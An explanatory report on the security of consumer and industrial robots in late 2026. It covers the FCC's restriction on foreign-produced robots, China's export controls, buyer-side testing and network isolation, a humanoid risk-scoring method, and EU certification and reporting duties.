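The restriction depends on where a robot is produced, not on the maker's nationality. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) warned that the listing is not limited to China or other adversaries and may affect companies headquartered in the United States. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* pointed out that a foreign-owned company that produces in the United States may escape the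 restriction.

The test measures the cost of parts, so the result does not depend on who hosts the robot's AI model, runs its message broker or signs its updates. A robot with American motors could pass even if a foreign company can still change its software.

### Robots already on sale and in use

The restriction applies only to new models. According to the fact sheet that the FCC (2026) published with its notice, shops can keep importing and selling any model authorised before July 28, and owners can keep using robots they have already bought. A maker could therefore keep selling an authorised robot for years, but it could not get the authorisation needed to sell a new variant. The listing does not affect purchases by the federal government.

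Robots with known weaknesses can stay in use for the same reason. FDD's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), a submission to the FCC from a Washington think tank, argued for stricter rules because equipment linked to companies on the list remains installed across critical sectors. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the FCC proposed on July 21 to stop the import and marketing of foreign "military-grade" drones that it had already authorised. No such proposal exists for robots, but one may follow, since the drone rules have been the model so far.

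Since December 2025, FCC rules have barred makers of covered equipment from using the usual procedure for changing a device after its authorisation. The robot listing would therefore have stopped makers from sending even security patches to robots in American homes. On the day of the listing, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) suspended that ban for robots already authorised, until at least January 1, 2029. The waiver covers software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including those that fix vulnerabilities or keep a robot compatible with other systems.

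Without the waiver, Unitree could not have lawfully sent American owners the September firmware that reportedly fixes the UniBLEed flaws. But the waiver also lets makers keep sending over-the-air updates, and according to Cooley, the agencies' determination listed insecure updates of this kind among the dangers of foreign robots. A maker can send a patch and a hidden function in the same file. Minor changes generally require no filing with the FCC, so the agency would not normally see the file before the robot installed it.

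It is also unclear how the waiver applies to new AI model weights. An update that helps a robot avoid people on stairs plainly mitigates harm, but one that teaches it to fold towels might not, and the maker could put both into a single set of weights. If the waiver ends in 2029, foreign makers will lose a lawful way to fix flaws in robots that Americans still own.

### Conditional approval and the Intel waiver

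A maker can apply for an exemption called a Conditional Approval. Only the Department of War can grant one for robots, but the Department of Homeland Security can also grant them for drones, routers and inverters. Steptoe says the application deadline is January 1, 2028.

Applicants must disclose every owner with a stake of at least 5%, the nationality of their directors and executives, and any foreign government's ownership, financing or influence. They must also list the robot's parts and each part's country of origin, say where the design, software and firmware come from, and identify who is responsible for software updates. The last item bears directly on who controls a robot in use, but a maker whose robot passes the 65% test does not need an exemption and so does not have to disclose it.

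The rest of the application is about industrial policy. A maker must explain why it does not build the robot in the United States and present a plan for moving production there, with dates, investments and expected hiring. According to Cooley, it must then report its progress every quarter. The categories Steptoe lists do not include an independent security test. The department will assess security risks and may ask for more, but a maker could apparently meet the published requirements without showing anyone how the robot's remote access works.

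It is unclear whether any robot had received a Conditional Approval by early December 2026. The one known concession is a different kind of exemption, and it went to a company that uses robots, the chipmaker Intel. Intel runs thousands of small transport robots in its US factories, according to WinFuture's *Intel warnt* (2026). Hess (2026) reported in *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban* that Intel feared these machines would no longer get equipment updates, which could hamper its US chip production.

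The existing waiver covers only software, so it did not let suppliers replace discontinued parts in authorised robots, a hardware change that the listing forbids. On October 22 the FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver to avoid disruption for the customers of its US chip factories (Collins, 2026, *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*). *Covered List Roundup*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the Intel waiver as the first permission to modify the hardware of a robot authorised before the listing.

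Other companies could request similar waivers. According to Cooley, the changes should not improve the robot, turn it into a distinct product or replace an American part with a foreign one. Intel had an unusually good case because the government wants more chips made in the United States. A hospital with a few foreign delivery robots and no telecoms lawyer would find the process much harder.

### Surveillance, hijacking and supply

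The agencies gave two grounds for the listing, one of which was cybersecurity. They wrote that hostile actors could use robots' data to watch Americans and help foreign intelligence services, or could "remotely commandeer the robots". The Go1's tunnel and the later Bluetooth takeovers show that this is technically possible, but not that a government has done it.

The other ground was dependence on foreign suppliers. *Robotic vacuums may soon be banned. Here’s why* (2026) quotes the determination's warning about "the whims of foreign entities" that could disrupt supplies whenever they chose. This concern has little to do with remote access, since it would apply equally to a robot with no cameras and perfect security if American warehouses depended on it and could buy it from only one country.

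Chinese robots raise greater concern about surveillance because of China's laws. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they know of it. Rules in force since September 2021 also require companies to report vulnerabilities in their network products to the industry ministry within two days. The Chinese government could therefore learn of a flaw in a Chinese robot months before the robot's owners abroad do, and could order the maker to use its existing access to the robot.

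How far this goes in practice is disputed. The intelligence law refers to cooperation "in accordance with law", and it is uncertain how Chinese agencies would apply it to a company's customers abroad. No robot maker is publicly known to have received such an order, although the secrecy requirement makes that weak evidence. Other governments also have compulsory powers. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require American service providers to hand over data they store abroad, so a European factory with an American robot has some reason for the same concern. But an American company can challenge such an order in an independent court, and Chinese companies have no comparable protection against the state.

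### Beijing's reply and other objections

China's commerce ministry replied on July 30. Xinhua's *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products* (2026) reports that a spokesperson accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and interfering in normal trade. The ministry demanded that the US revoke the measures and threatened "resolute countermeasures". The ministry did not address what Chinese law could require of a robot maker.

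The listing treats a robot from Japan or Germany the same as one from China, which on its face contradicts the charge of discrimination. But Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) described the prohibition as "country-agnostic on its face but widely understood to target" Chinese technology. Chinese companies are also among the largest producers of robot vacuums and humanoids, so much of the burden of even a strictly neutral rule would fall on them.

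The neutral wording also covers robots from allied countries. Project DISCO, a blog run by the technology industry association CCIA, argued that equipment from a close ally does not carry the same risk. CCIA estimated that the FCC's recent restrictions by place of manufacture could cost US businesses and consumers about $4.4 billion over five years. That total covers more than robots, and CCIA's members have a commercial interest in cheaper imports. Still, security concerns do not easily explain why a Japanese warehouse robot should face the same ban as one whose maker is subject to Chinese intelligence law. Concern about dependence on foreign suppliers is a better explanation, since a ban on all imports also protects American factories from competitors in friendly countries.

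Under a more targeted rule, in effect since October 13, the FCC refuses to authorise products that contain certain logic-bearing components, such as processors, from companies named on the Covered List, wherever the products are made. Wiley reports that the FCC had already blocked two products because of components from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. The July version of the list did not name Unitree, so the rule would not block an American robot built around a Unitree computer.

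### Does origin predict the risk?

Robots from American companies have also had serious flaws. The largest fleet in the 2026 cases belonged to customers of SharkNinja, a Massachusetts company. An intruder could lock the operator out of Ghost Robotics' US-made Vision 60, and iRobot was still an American company when pictures from its test homes leaked. Researchers did not choose these cases at random, so the cases do not establish which country's robots are worse on average.

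Moving production to the United States would not have prevented the flaws either. A Shark vacuum built in Ohio with the same cloud permissions would have been just as exposed, and a manufacturer can install a shared key, like the one behind UniPwn, in robots built anywhere.

However, the case for looking at origin rests on a state's power to compel the maker, not on foreign robots having more bugs. A bug is an accident that anyone may discover, and a maker that learns of it usually has some reason to fix it. A compelled maker does not need a bug, because it already has valid credentials and can send an update with a genuine signature, which the robot will accept. An earlier security test would not find the harmful software, because it would not yet exist. Patching would not remove the risk either, because the maker writes the patches. The state could also wait until a crisis and then act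 on the whole fleet at once.

This is the best argument for the restriction. Even without proof of misuse, it justifies treating a company under Chinese jurisdiction differently from one that has merely made mistakes, at least for robots in power stations, ports or military bases. The argument is weaker for a robot vacuum in a home, although an intelligence service might want to see into some officials' homes.

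The FCC's test fits this argument poorly because it is based on where the parts were made, while a government's power to compel depends on where the company and the staff with the keys are. The listing would not cover a Roomba built in the United States with enough American parts, even though iRobot now has a Chinese parent company. It would cover the same vacuum if a purely American company built it in Vietnam and kept every key in Boston. The government could target the risk more closely by asking every maker, foreign or domestic, who can update a robot and which governments can give those people orders. The application for a Conditional Approval already includes most of these questions.

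The compulsion argument also applies most directly to the robots the listing does not restrict. A G1 in an American laboratory accepts Unitree's updates today and will continue to under the FCC's waiver. Blocking new models slows the growth in the number of exposed machines, which is worthwhile if robots become common, but it does not reduce the access makers already have.

The European Union has relied mainly on product rules that set security requirements for makers from any country. These rules address bugs better than the FCC's listing does, but a maker could comply with all of them and still be unable to refuse an order from its own government.

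### China's export controls

China also restricted the trade, announcing on November 30, 2026 that exporters will need a licence for certain legged robots and related items from December 29, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The commerce ministry cited military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal as the reason for the controls, and promised to approve applications that meet its requirements. It had threatened countermeasures in July but did not describe the new controls as a countermeasure.

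TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) reports that China's controls cover certain robots, including some that combine wheels and legs, along with components, software and technologies. *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) reports that Unitree's shares fell after the announcement of the controls.

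Early reports differ on which robots need a Chinese export licence. Faisal (2026), in *China Imposes Export Controls on Legged Robots and Robot AI Software*, lists seven thresholds and says a robot that meets any one of them needs a licence. They include a weight of at least 80 kg with the battery or 65 kg without it, a top speed of at least 20 km/h, a range of at least 15 km, and radio or satellite communication. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) treats weight as the deciding factor, which would exempt small humanoids such as Unitree's R1, but it was written without the full list of controlled items.

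Faisal's version cannot be complete. Almost every commercial robot communicates by radio, so the radio threshold alone would cover nearly all of them and make the other six thresholds pointless. The official text probably specifies a particular kind of radio link or requires some combination of features. Until exporters know which, the owner of a G1 cannot be sure whether a replacement would need a licence.

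The controls strengthen the American argument about supply, because a US company that buys robot joints from China may soon need the Chinese government's permission to keep building its own robots. The July determination described this kind of dependence. The controls also give American makers another reason to avoid Chinese parts, in addition to the FCC's 65% test, which already penalises makers for using them.

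The software controls may matter more to people who already own a Chinese robot. If China treats an over-the-air update as an export of controlled software, a maker might need a licence from Beijing before it could send a fix to a robot in Europe or the United States. A security fix for an American owner would then depend on that licence and, for as long as the listing lasts, on the FCC's waiver. Neither the ministry's published remarks nor the early reports settle whether China will treat updates this way.

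## How robots are tested and isolated as of late 2026

The FCC's listing does not remove foreign robots that Americans already own, and it does not cover domestic robots with badly secured servers. Buyers, and hospitals or schools that host another organisation's robot, still have to work out who can connect to the machine. A formal certificate may provide part of the answer. A buyer can find out more by examining the robot and its documents and by controlling the network it joins, without breaking into any system.

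### Searching the public record

The easiest check is to look up known flaws. A buyer should search for the maker, the phone app and the main software components as well as the model, since one flaw can affect several products, as UniPwn did. A published entry may also suggest a test. For example, the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-12991 Detail* describes a flaw that locks out a Vision 60's operator, so a buyer who read it would know to test what the robot does when its operator is cut off.

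A search can find a robot's known flaws and show how quickly the maker fixed them, but it cannot show that the robot has no others. Statistics about robot flaws have the same limit. On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community launched an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics reported the database's first analysis, which used data up to November 16.

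| Records | Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,134 assessed records of all kinds | An attacker can use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 | 79.1% |
| 1,134 assessed records of all kinds | An attacker has to touch the hardware | 8 | 0.7% |
| 255 robot records | An attacker can use the flaw over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| 255 robot records | The database has confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
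| 255 robot records | The flaw could have serious effects on physical safety, in the group's own judgement | 81 | 31.8% |

The 79% includes flaws in drones and AI software, so it is not the share of robot flaws that an intruder could use without touching the machine. All the figures count flaws, not machines, so a flaw in a million vacuums counts the same as a flaw in one laboratory prototype. The number of confirmed fixes is a minimum, because the other 128 records may include flaws that a maker fixed on its server without telling anyone.

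The figures also depend on what researchers chose to examine. Researchers can study a phone app or a downloaded update at a desk, but testing a hardware attack may mean opening, and possibly ruining, a robot that costs tens of thousands of dollars. The fact that only eight records require touching the hardware is therefore weak evidence that robots resist tampering. In 2017 the security firm IOActive found nearly 50 flaws in the dozen or so robots it chose to study, and choosing other robots would have produced a different list. IOActive (2026) argues that AI has sharply reduced the expertise this work requires. If so, the database will probably grow quickly even if robots become no less secure.

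The security firm VicOne helped build the database. According to CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, researchers from VicOne's LAB R7 also organise the community's hacking events. VicOne stands to gain commercially from concern about robot security, but the database is open, so outsiders can check its records.

Putting several products through the same tests makes them easier to compare. On September 2, 2025, two South Korean agencies, the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) and the Korea Consumer Agency, published an assessment of six robot vacuums from Samsung, LG, Narwal, Dreame, Roborock and Ecovacs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Internet and Security Agency and Consumer Agency released security assessment findings*. The agencies checked 40 items covering the phone app, the maker's update and privacy policies, and the device itself, according to The Asia Business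 Daily's *Security Vulnerabilities Found in Cameras of Chinese Robot Vacuums*. They found weaknesses that could expose photos of the inside of a home or let a stranger turn on the camera.

The Samsung and LG vacuums did best overall, while those from Dreame and Ecovacs had relatively weak hardware protection. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Security flaws found in Ecovacs, Dreame robot vacuums* also reported that firmware settings were generally inadequate on all six. KISA said that the makers had since fixed the problems it told them to address immediately, so the published results describe software that many of the vacuums no longer run.

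### What the maker will put in writing

A buyer can ask the maker for two lists before signing anything. The first should cover every connection the robot can make, including those through Bluetooth, a cellular modem, the phone app or a control tablet. For each connection, the maker should explain what it carries, who can log in at the other end and how the owner can close it. The second list, usually called a software bill of materials, gives the programs and libraries on the robot with their version numbers.

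The software list lets a buyer find parts that no longer receive security fixes, such as the outdated version of ROS 2 that works with the G1's internal bus. It might also have exposed the tunnel on Unitree's Go1, because a laboratory that saw a CloudSail client on the list would have had a reason to ask what it was for.

Neither list is conclusive by itself. A maker can leave out a connection by mistake or on purpose, and it may not know everything its suppliers have included. A component list also doesn't show how the maker has configured each program. A refusal to provide a list is ambiguous too, since some companies treat the contents of their software as a trade secret. The lists are still useful because a buyer who finds a connection missing from a signed document has a specific complaint to make.

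Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) warned that attackers are likely to target the credentials, cloud services and update channels that control robots. Buyers can't see these systems, but they can ask whether each robot has its own credential and who can approve an update. Testing the answers would mean probing the maker's servers, which is generally illegal without permission. Buyers can instead ask for a report from an independent firm that the maker has allowed to test them.

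### Recording from the first start

CIIRC CTU recommends that acceptance tests for a sensitive site include a recording from the first start-up, a list of the services running on the robot, and a baseline of its normal traffic. The organisation deploying the robot then approves the connections it wants and monitors for anything unusual.

The recorder should be on the router or switch, where the robot's software cannot interfere with it. It should be running before anyone first turns the robot on, because a new robot may register itself, download an update and contact servers it never uses again. The technician can also check from another computer on the same network which services the robot offers and whether they require a login. On the Vision 60, this check would have revealed the open administration page.

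A recording of the robot's network traffic shows which addresses it contacts, when, and how much data travels in each direction. The buyer can compare this with the maker's list of connections. An address missing from the list needs an explanation, although it may be a public time server. If a listed connection never appears in the recording, the test has not covered it. If the maker describes a 5 KB report every five minutes, the robot should send about 1.4 MB a day plus some overhead, and 200 MB would mean that the description is incomplete.

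Many makers rent their servers from a large cloud company, so a server's address may identify only the cloud company and not the service using it. Reading encrypted content requires either access to the robot's internals, which Mayoral-Vilches had with the G1, or a test mode that the maker provides. Most buyers have neither, so they can usually tell that a robot is sending roughly the expected amount of data to an expected company, but not what the data contains.

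### What a clean recording can miss

Traffic that uses a cellular modem never reaches the building's router. Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo area, dealt with this problem in 2025 when it tested two electric buses. A bus maker can have the same kind of access to its vehicles as a robot maker has to its robots. One bus was new and came from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was three years old and came from the Dutch company VDL. Fortune (2025) reported that Ruter's staff drove the buses in underground mines to cut off outside signals.

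Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reported that Yutong could reach the control system for its bus's battery and power supply through a mobile network, using a Romanian SIM card, so in theory it could stop the bus. The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates. EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025) reported that Ruter also investigated surveillance and found that the cameras were not connected to the internet.

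The test is good evidence of what Yutong could do, but it doesn't show that Yutong had ever stopped a bus remotely. Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests* reported that Ruter's chief executive described the result as a move "from concern to concrete knowledge" and that Ruter announced stricter security requirements for its buses.

Few buyers can test a robot in a mine, but they can do a simpler test. They can check the specifications for a SIM card or modem, then turn off the Wi-Fi and see whether a phone in another building still shows the robot as online. If it does, the robot has another connection. Even if the robot appears offline, it could still have an idle modem.

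An idle channel is the hardest kind to find, even on a network the buyer controls. Suppose a museum leases a robot to guide visitors, and its staff record the robot's traffic for a week. Every five minutes the robot sends a 5 KB report to a server on the maker's list, for a total of 2,016 reports and about 10 MB, and the server replies to each with a short acknowledgement. Once a night the robot asks a second listed server for updates. The traffic does not change when the staff play speech near the robot or cover its camera.

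The robot's software also contains a support function that the maker did not mention. If an acknowledgement includes a certain marker, the robot opens a tunnel to the same server. The maker's engineers use the function only when a robot breaks down, and this one did not break down all week. In the sixth week, an engineer, or someone with an engineer's stolen login, sends the marker and watches visitors through the camera. The museum's firewall allows the connection because the server is approved.

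No recording made beforehand can rule out the museum's tunnel, because it opens when somebody decides to use it. A longer recording would help if the tunnel opened at random. If it opened on an average of one day in 30, a seven-day recording would miss it 79% of the time and a 90-day recording about 5%.

Permanent monitoring works better than a longer test. Modest-quality video at 1 megabit per second uses 7.5 MB a minute. The robot normally sends about 1.4 MB a day, so an alarm set at 10 MB a day would go off within two minutes. Someone would have seen the room by then, but the staff would know about the transmission. The alarm would be much less useful against someone trying to move the robot, because a command to walk forward is small enough to be mistaken for an ordinary acknowledgement.

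A buyer's recording of network traffic may also miss a fault on the maker's server. Before DJI fixed its message broker, the owner of a Romo vacuum could have recorded the vacuum's traffic for months and seen only an encrypted connection to DJI, because the broker passed the data on to other customers after the data had left the house.

### Stopping the robot with the network cut

The next test needs a clear floor and, for a humanoid, a support harness. The tester starts the robot walking and disconnects the building from the internet, leaving the local Wi-Fi on. If the app's stop command no longer works, the command depends on the maker's servers. The tester then repeats the walk and switches off the Wi-Fi as well. The robot may halt, sit down or carry on with its last instruction, and the tester measures how far it goes. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and takes five seconds to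 react will cover five metres, which is more than the width of most corridors.

Next, the tester presses the button on the machine while every network is off. The tester also checks what happens when the robot reconnects, because some message brokers store commands for an offline device and deliver them when it returns. A robot that suddenly acts on an old command could hurt someone who has just walked up to it.

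These tests do not cover an intruder who takes over from the operator and keeps the connection alive. In that case, only a stop that works independently of the network will help. A successful press of the stop button does not show whether software can override it, because that depends on the wiring. To find out, the buyer needs a circuit diagram or a written answer from the maker.

### Testing again after an update

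An update can make all these results out of date, but the original recording is still useful as a baseline. A new address or a doubling of daily traffic is much easier to spot against last month's figures than on a first inspection.

If a robot receives an update every month and a full test takes two days, repeating the full test after each update takes 24 working days a year. A sensible compromise is to repeat the stop test and record a day of traffic after every update, and to run the full set of tests only for new AI models and major versions. The organisation should also test on fixed dates to catch changes to a model on the maker's server.

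Repeated tests are better at finding new problems than at confirming that the maker has fixed an old one. To confirm a fix, someone has to repeat the original attack on the new software, and most buyers lack the skill to do this safely. They depend on the researcher who found the flaw, who may not have repeated the attack, as with Laflamme and the G1.

### A score for a whole robot

Buyers comparing robots may prefer a single figure for each one's security. Priyanka Prakash Surve and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev proposed a way to calculate one in *SoK*, a 2025 survey of humanoid security (not the 2026 survey with the same short title). They drew 39 attacks and 35 defences from 89 earlier studies. Their method, RISK-MAP, estimates how well a robot's defences cover the attacks that apply to it.

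The assessor first gives each attack a severity, which is its likelihood multiplied by its impact, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks that do not apply to the robot drop out. The assessor then rates how well each defence works against each attack in general, and how fully the robot implements that defence. Multiplying these two ratings gives the defence's effective coverage, *e*. The remaining steps combine the defences and average the results:

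Coverage of one attack = 1 − (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)(1 − *e*₃)…

Score = 100 × (sum of severity × coverage) ÷ (sum of severity)

For example, an imaginary robot faces two attacks. The first, a forged update, has a likelihood of 0.5 and an impact of 0.8, so its severity is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. One defence against it rates 0.75, but the maker has only half implemented it, which gives 0.375. Another rates 0.5 and the maker has fully implemented it, which gives 0.5. Together they cover 1 − (0.625 × 0.5), or about 0.69, of the attack. The second attack, eavesdropping on the local network, has a severity of 0.1, and the robot has no defence against it. The robot's score is 100 × (0.4 × 0.69) ÷ (0.4 + 0.1), or about 55%.

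Surve and colleagues applied the method to three humanoids. Digit, a warehouse robot from the US company Agility Robotics, scored 79.5%. The G1 EDU scored 48.9%, and Pepper, a social robot from SoftBank, scored 39.9%. The team repeated each calculation 1,000 times with the inputs varied by up to 25%, which produced margins of about three or four percentage points.

Those margins make the scores look more certain than they are. The team worked from public datasheets, official documents and a standard deployment scenario, and did not test the robots for the assessment. A document may describe encryption but omit that every robot has the same key, an error that would be much larger than 25%. Random errors also tend to cancel out over 39 attacks, but flattering documents would push all the ratings in the same direction. The survey came out in August 2025, a month before the UniPwn flaws became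 public, so the G1 EDU's score could not reflect them.

The formula also assumes that defences fail independently, but an intruder with root access can often switch off several at once. Surve and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank robots with very different abilities, because a simpler machine can score higher just by lacking the parts that attackers would target. They recommend the method mainly for finding the weak points of one robot.

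Mayoral-Vilches objected more broadly that researchers were building frameworks for humanoid security before they had enough evidence from real machines, although he valued the survey's vocabulary and structure. He sells hands-on security work, but the timing of the G1 EDU's score supports his point. The list of attacks also omits a maker's use of access it built in itself, though it includes updates from a compromised server and dormant code that waits for a trigger. A robot could therefore in principle score 100% and still send its maker everything it records.

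### Three ways to contain a robot

No test can rule out a dormant channel, so an organisation also has to decide how much the robot could reveal or reach if it had one. CIIRC CTU describes three options and recommends an isolated network zone for most organisations. The idea of dividing a network into zones and controlling the routes between them comes from IEC 62443, a series of international standards for securing industrial systems.

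An isolated robot has its own network switch or a separate virtual network, with no direct access to the internet. A firewall allows only connections on an approved list, and these pass through a proxy, an intermediate server that checks who is connecting. Speech recognition and other AI models run on a computer inside the isolated network, so the robot does not have to send raw sound and video to a cloud service. A separate server logs who used the robot, which commands it received and which addresses it tried to contact.

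The organisation has to pay for this equipment and for someone to revise the approved list whenever the maker moves a server. The zone also leaves approved connections open, so if the museum put its robot in a zone but approved the maker's server, the tunnel would still work. The proxy could read the traffic only if the robot accepted the proxy's certificate in place of the maker's. A well-designed robot rejects that certificate, because otherwise an intruder could read the traffic in the same way. A network zone also does not stop someone nearby from connecting over Bluetooth.

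Keeping the robot fully offline gives the strongest protection against data leaving the site, provided it has no cellular modem. The owner loses over-the-air updates, remote management and some AI functions. Mayoral-Vilches considered staying offline the only guarantee for truly sensitive sites but acknowledged that it defeats many of the G1's intended uses. The G1's mapping software expects the operator to be on the same local network, so "offline" often means a local network with no route to the internet.

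An isolated robot that gets no updates keeps any flaws that someone nearby can exploit over Bluetooth. Isolation can also end by accident. A robot may store its logs and send them months later, when a repair shop connects it to the internet.

The third choice is to modify the firmware to remove the unwanted functions. The G1's automatic restarts and encrypted settings make this difficult. Mayoral-Vilches also found that the robot's software blocks the debugging tools engineers use to examine a running program, and that Unitree has scrambled the code to make it hard to read.

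CIIRC CTU notes that unauthorised modification voids Unitree's warranty and that the owner may lose the official app, updates and some maintenance. The owner then needs its own engineers to fix security flaws for as long as it keeps the robot. The engineers also have to repeat the stop tests, since a change meant to disable telemetry could affect the programs that keep the robot upright. CIIRC CTU considers modification worthwhile only where independence from the maker is the priority.

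Few households can do any of this, but many home routers offer a guest network. Using one for a vacuum separates it from the family's computers but does not stop it from contacting its maker. KISA advises owners to set strong passwords and install updates regularly. Its guidelines also cover second-hand sales, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Internet & Security Agency Issues Security Guidelines*. A seller who forgets to reset a vacuum may give the buyer a map of the seller's home, and a buyer who doesn't reset it may leave the seller's account connected to the camera.

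## Certification and legal duties from 2025 to 2027

A buyer can record a robot's traffic but has no right to test the maker's server or inspect its update system. EU law is gradually making the maker responsible for these checks. Before selling a robot in Europe, a company must complete a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body shows that the product meets a legal requirement or standard. For most robots, the maker can do this alone, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, so the mark doesn't show that anyone else has examined the robot.

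### Dates now in force

| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | Security rules for internet-connected radio equipment |
| September 11, 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including protection against digital tampering |
| December 11, 2027 | The other main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| August 2, 2028 | New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation, at the latest |

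TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* describes January 20, 2027 as a cut-off date with no transition period. Only machines that reach the market before that date can follow the old directive. Some older documents give January 14, the date in the regulation before the EU corrected it.

Industry associations asked the Commission to postpone the Regulation's cybersecurity requirements until December 11, 2027. In April 2026 the Commission replied that it foresaw no delay, according to the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The EU amended the Regulation in July, but the wording reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* concerns AI and does not change the cybersecurity date.

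The Cyber Resilience Act will replace the radio equipment rules on December 11, 2027, according to *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339, replacing the Cybersecurity Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30*, a notice from CAICT, a Chinese research institute.

### Radio equipment and consumer devices

Almost any robot with Wi-Fi or a cellular modem counts as internet-connected radio equipment. The Radio Equipment Directive's cybersecurity rules protect networks from misuse, personal data from exposure and users from financial fraud, according to In Compliance Magazine's *RED's Cybersecurity Requirements Update*. The supporting standard, EN 18031, has a part for each purpose. A vacuum with a camera would normally need the first two parts, since the third is for products that handle money.

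EN 18031 is a harmonised standard, so authorities presume that a product that follows it is lawful unless they find otherwise. It requires robots to verify software updates and control access to sensitive functions. Makers must also document the network services a robot offers in its factory state and, with some exceptions, give each unit its own secret keys.

A maker can assess its own product only if it applies the relevant part of EN 18031 and avoids certain options in it, according to the European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*. One option lets owners use a product without any password. Another lets the maker of a connected toy leave out parental control, which could matter for a talking robot like Eiliko if it is sold as a toy. A maker that uses either option must have the product assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation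 that a national government has approved for this work. When the Commission issued the guidance, 24 notified bodies could assess cybersecurity under these rules.

Each part of EN 18031 also shows which of its requirements match ETSI EN 303 645, according to In Compliance Magazine. That older standard for consumer devices is voluntary, though some national laws and labels draw on it. It bans passwords shared by a whole product line and requires makers to tell consumers what sensors a device has and what telemetry it sends. It covers how the device communicates with cloud services but not the security of those services.

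### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most products that contain software and connect to a network or another device. Makers must sell these products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, according to the extract in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025). They must also provide free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Where feasible, they must deliver security fixes separately from new features.

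The Act can also treat a maker's server software as part of the robot. The European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 set three conditions for this: the processing takes place at a distance, the robot needs it for one of its functions, and the maker developed the software or had it specially commissioned. Functions include sending commands, delivering updates, setting up a user and checking identities. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the final guidance in July kept this test and applied it to several examples, including an industrial robot.

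However, the draft excluded servers that analyse telemetry only for statistics or future products. If Unitree used the reports the G1 sends every five minutes only for those purposes, the Act would not cover the server that receives them, though it could still cover the update server's software. Unitree would still have to consider whether the telemetry connection put the robot at risk.

The draft also gives the example of an intruder who gets into a maker's back-end systems and tries to send malicious commands. The maker has to protect the product against this, perhaps by having it verify each command cryptographically. But the Act does not regulate how the company organises or staffs those systems, so it would not directly address The Verge's question to DJI about employees looking into customers' homes.

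### What makers already have to report

According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 11, 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users.

The Act's reporting duties also cover older robots. Products sold before December 11, 2027 are generally exempt from its other requirements unless someone substantially modifies them later. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that reporting applies regardless of when the product reached the market, even after support has ended. If Unitree learned that criminals were exploiting a flaw in the discontinued Go1, it would have to report the attacks but would not necessarily have to fix the flaw.

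A flaw that only good-faith researchers have exploited does not trigger mandatory reporting. On the public evidence, the DJI and Shark flaws probably would not have required reporting. The unexplained client on Hookii's message broker might have, but only if Hookii had investigated it and found that it was an intruder.

### Machinery and learned safety functions

The Machinery Regulation covers industrial arms, warehouse robots and robot lawnmowers. It does not cover most household vacuums because the EU regulates them as domestic appliances.

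IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes requirement 1.1.9 of the Machinery Regulation, under which connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to "a hazardous situation". Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* adds that the machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and record every intervention in that software, including authorised ones. After an accident, this record could show that an update had arrived overnight. But the Regulation requires the log of safety software versions mainly so that national authorities can check conformity, and it gives a customer such as a care home no general right to that log.

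The standard EN 50742 is supposed to explain how to meet these requirements. The draft includes strong authentication, checks that commands come from an authorised source, and start-up software that accepts only programs signed by the maker. It also requires logs in a form that outsiders can read or convert. The standard was still in its final vote on October 5, 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. Makers may therefore have to meet the requirements in January 2027, before the Commission has recognised the standard.

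Outside assessment is compulsory for a short list of machines, including those that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" for a safety function. A robot that uses a learned model to decide when to stop for a person might qualify. Its maker could argue that the model is not self-evolving because its weights stay fixed between updates. Industry associations complained in 2025 that the category still had no settled definition.

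The July 2026 amendment moved most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk machines, on matters such as data quality and human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them by August 2028. They will not apply to every robot that uses AI. According to the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), AI used only for convenience, automation or better performance does not count as high-risk. The UK government expects relatively few current machines to meet the high-risk threshold.

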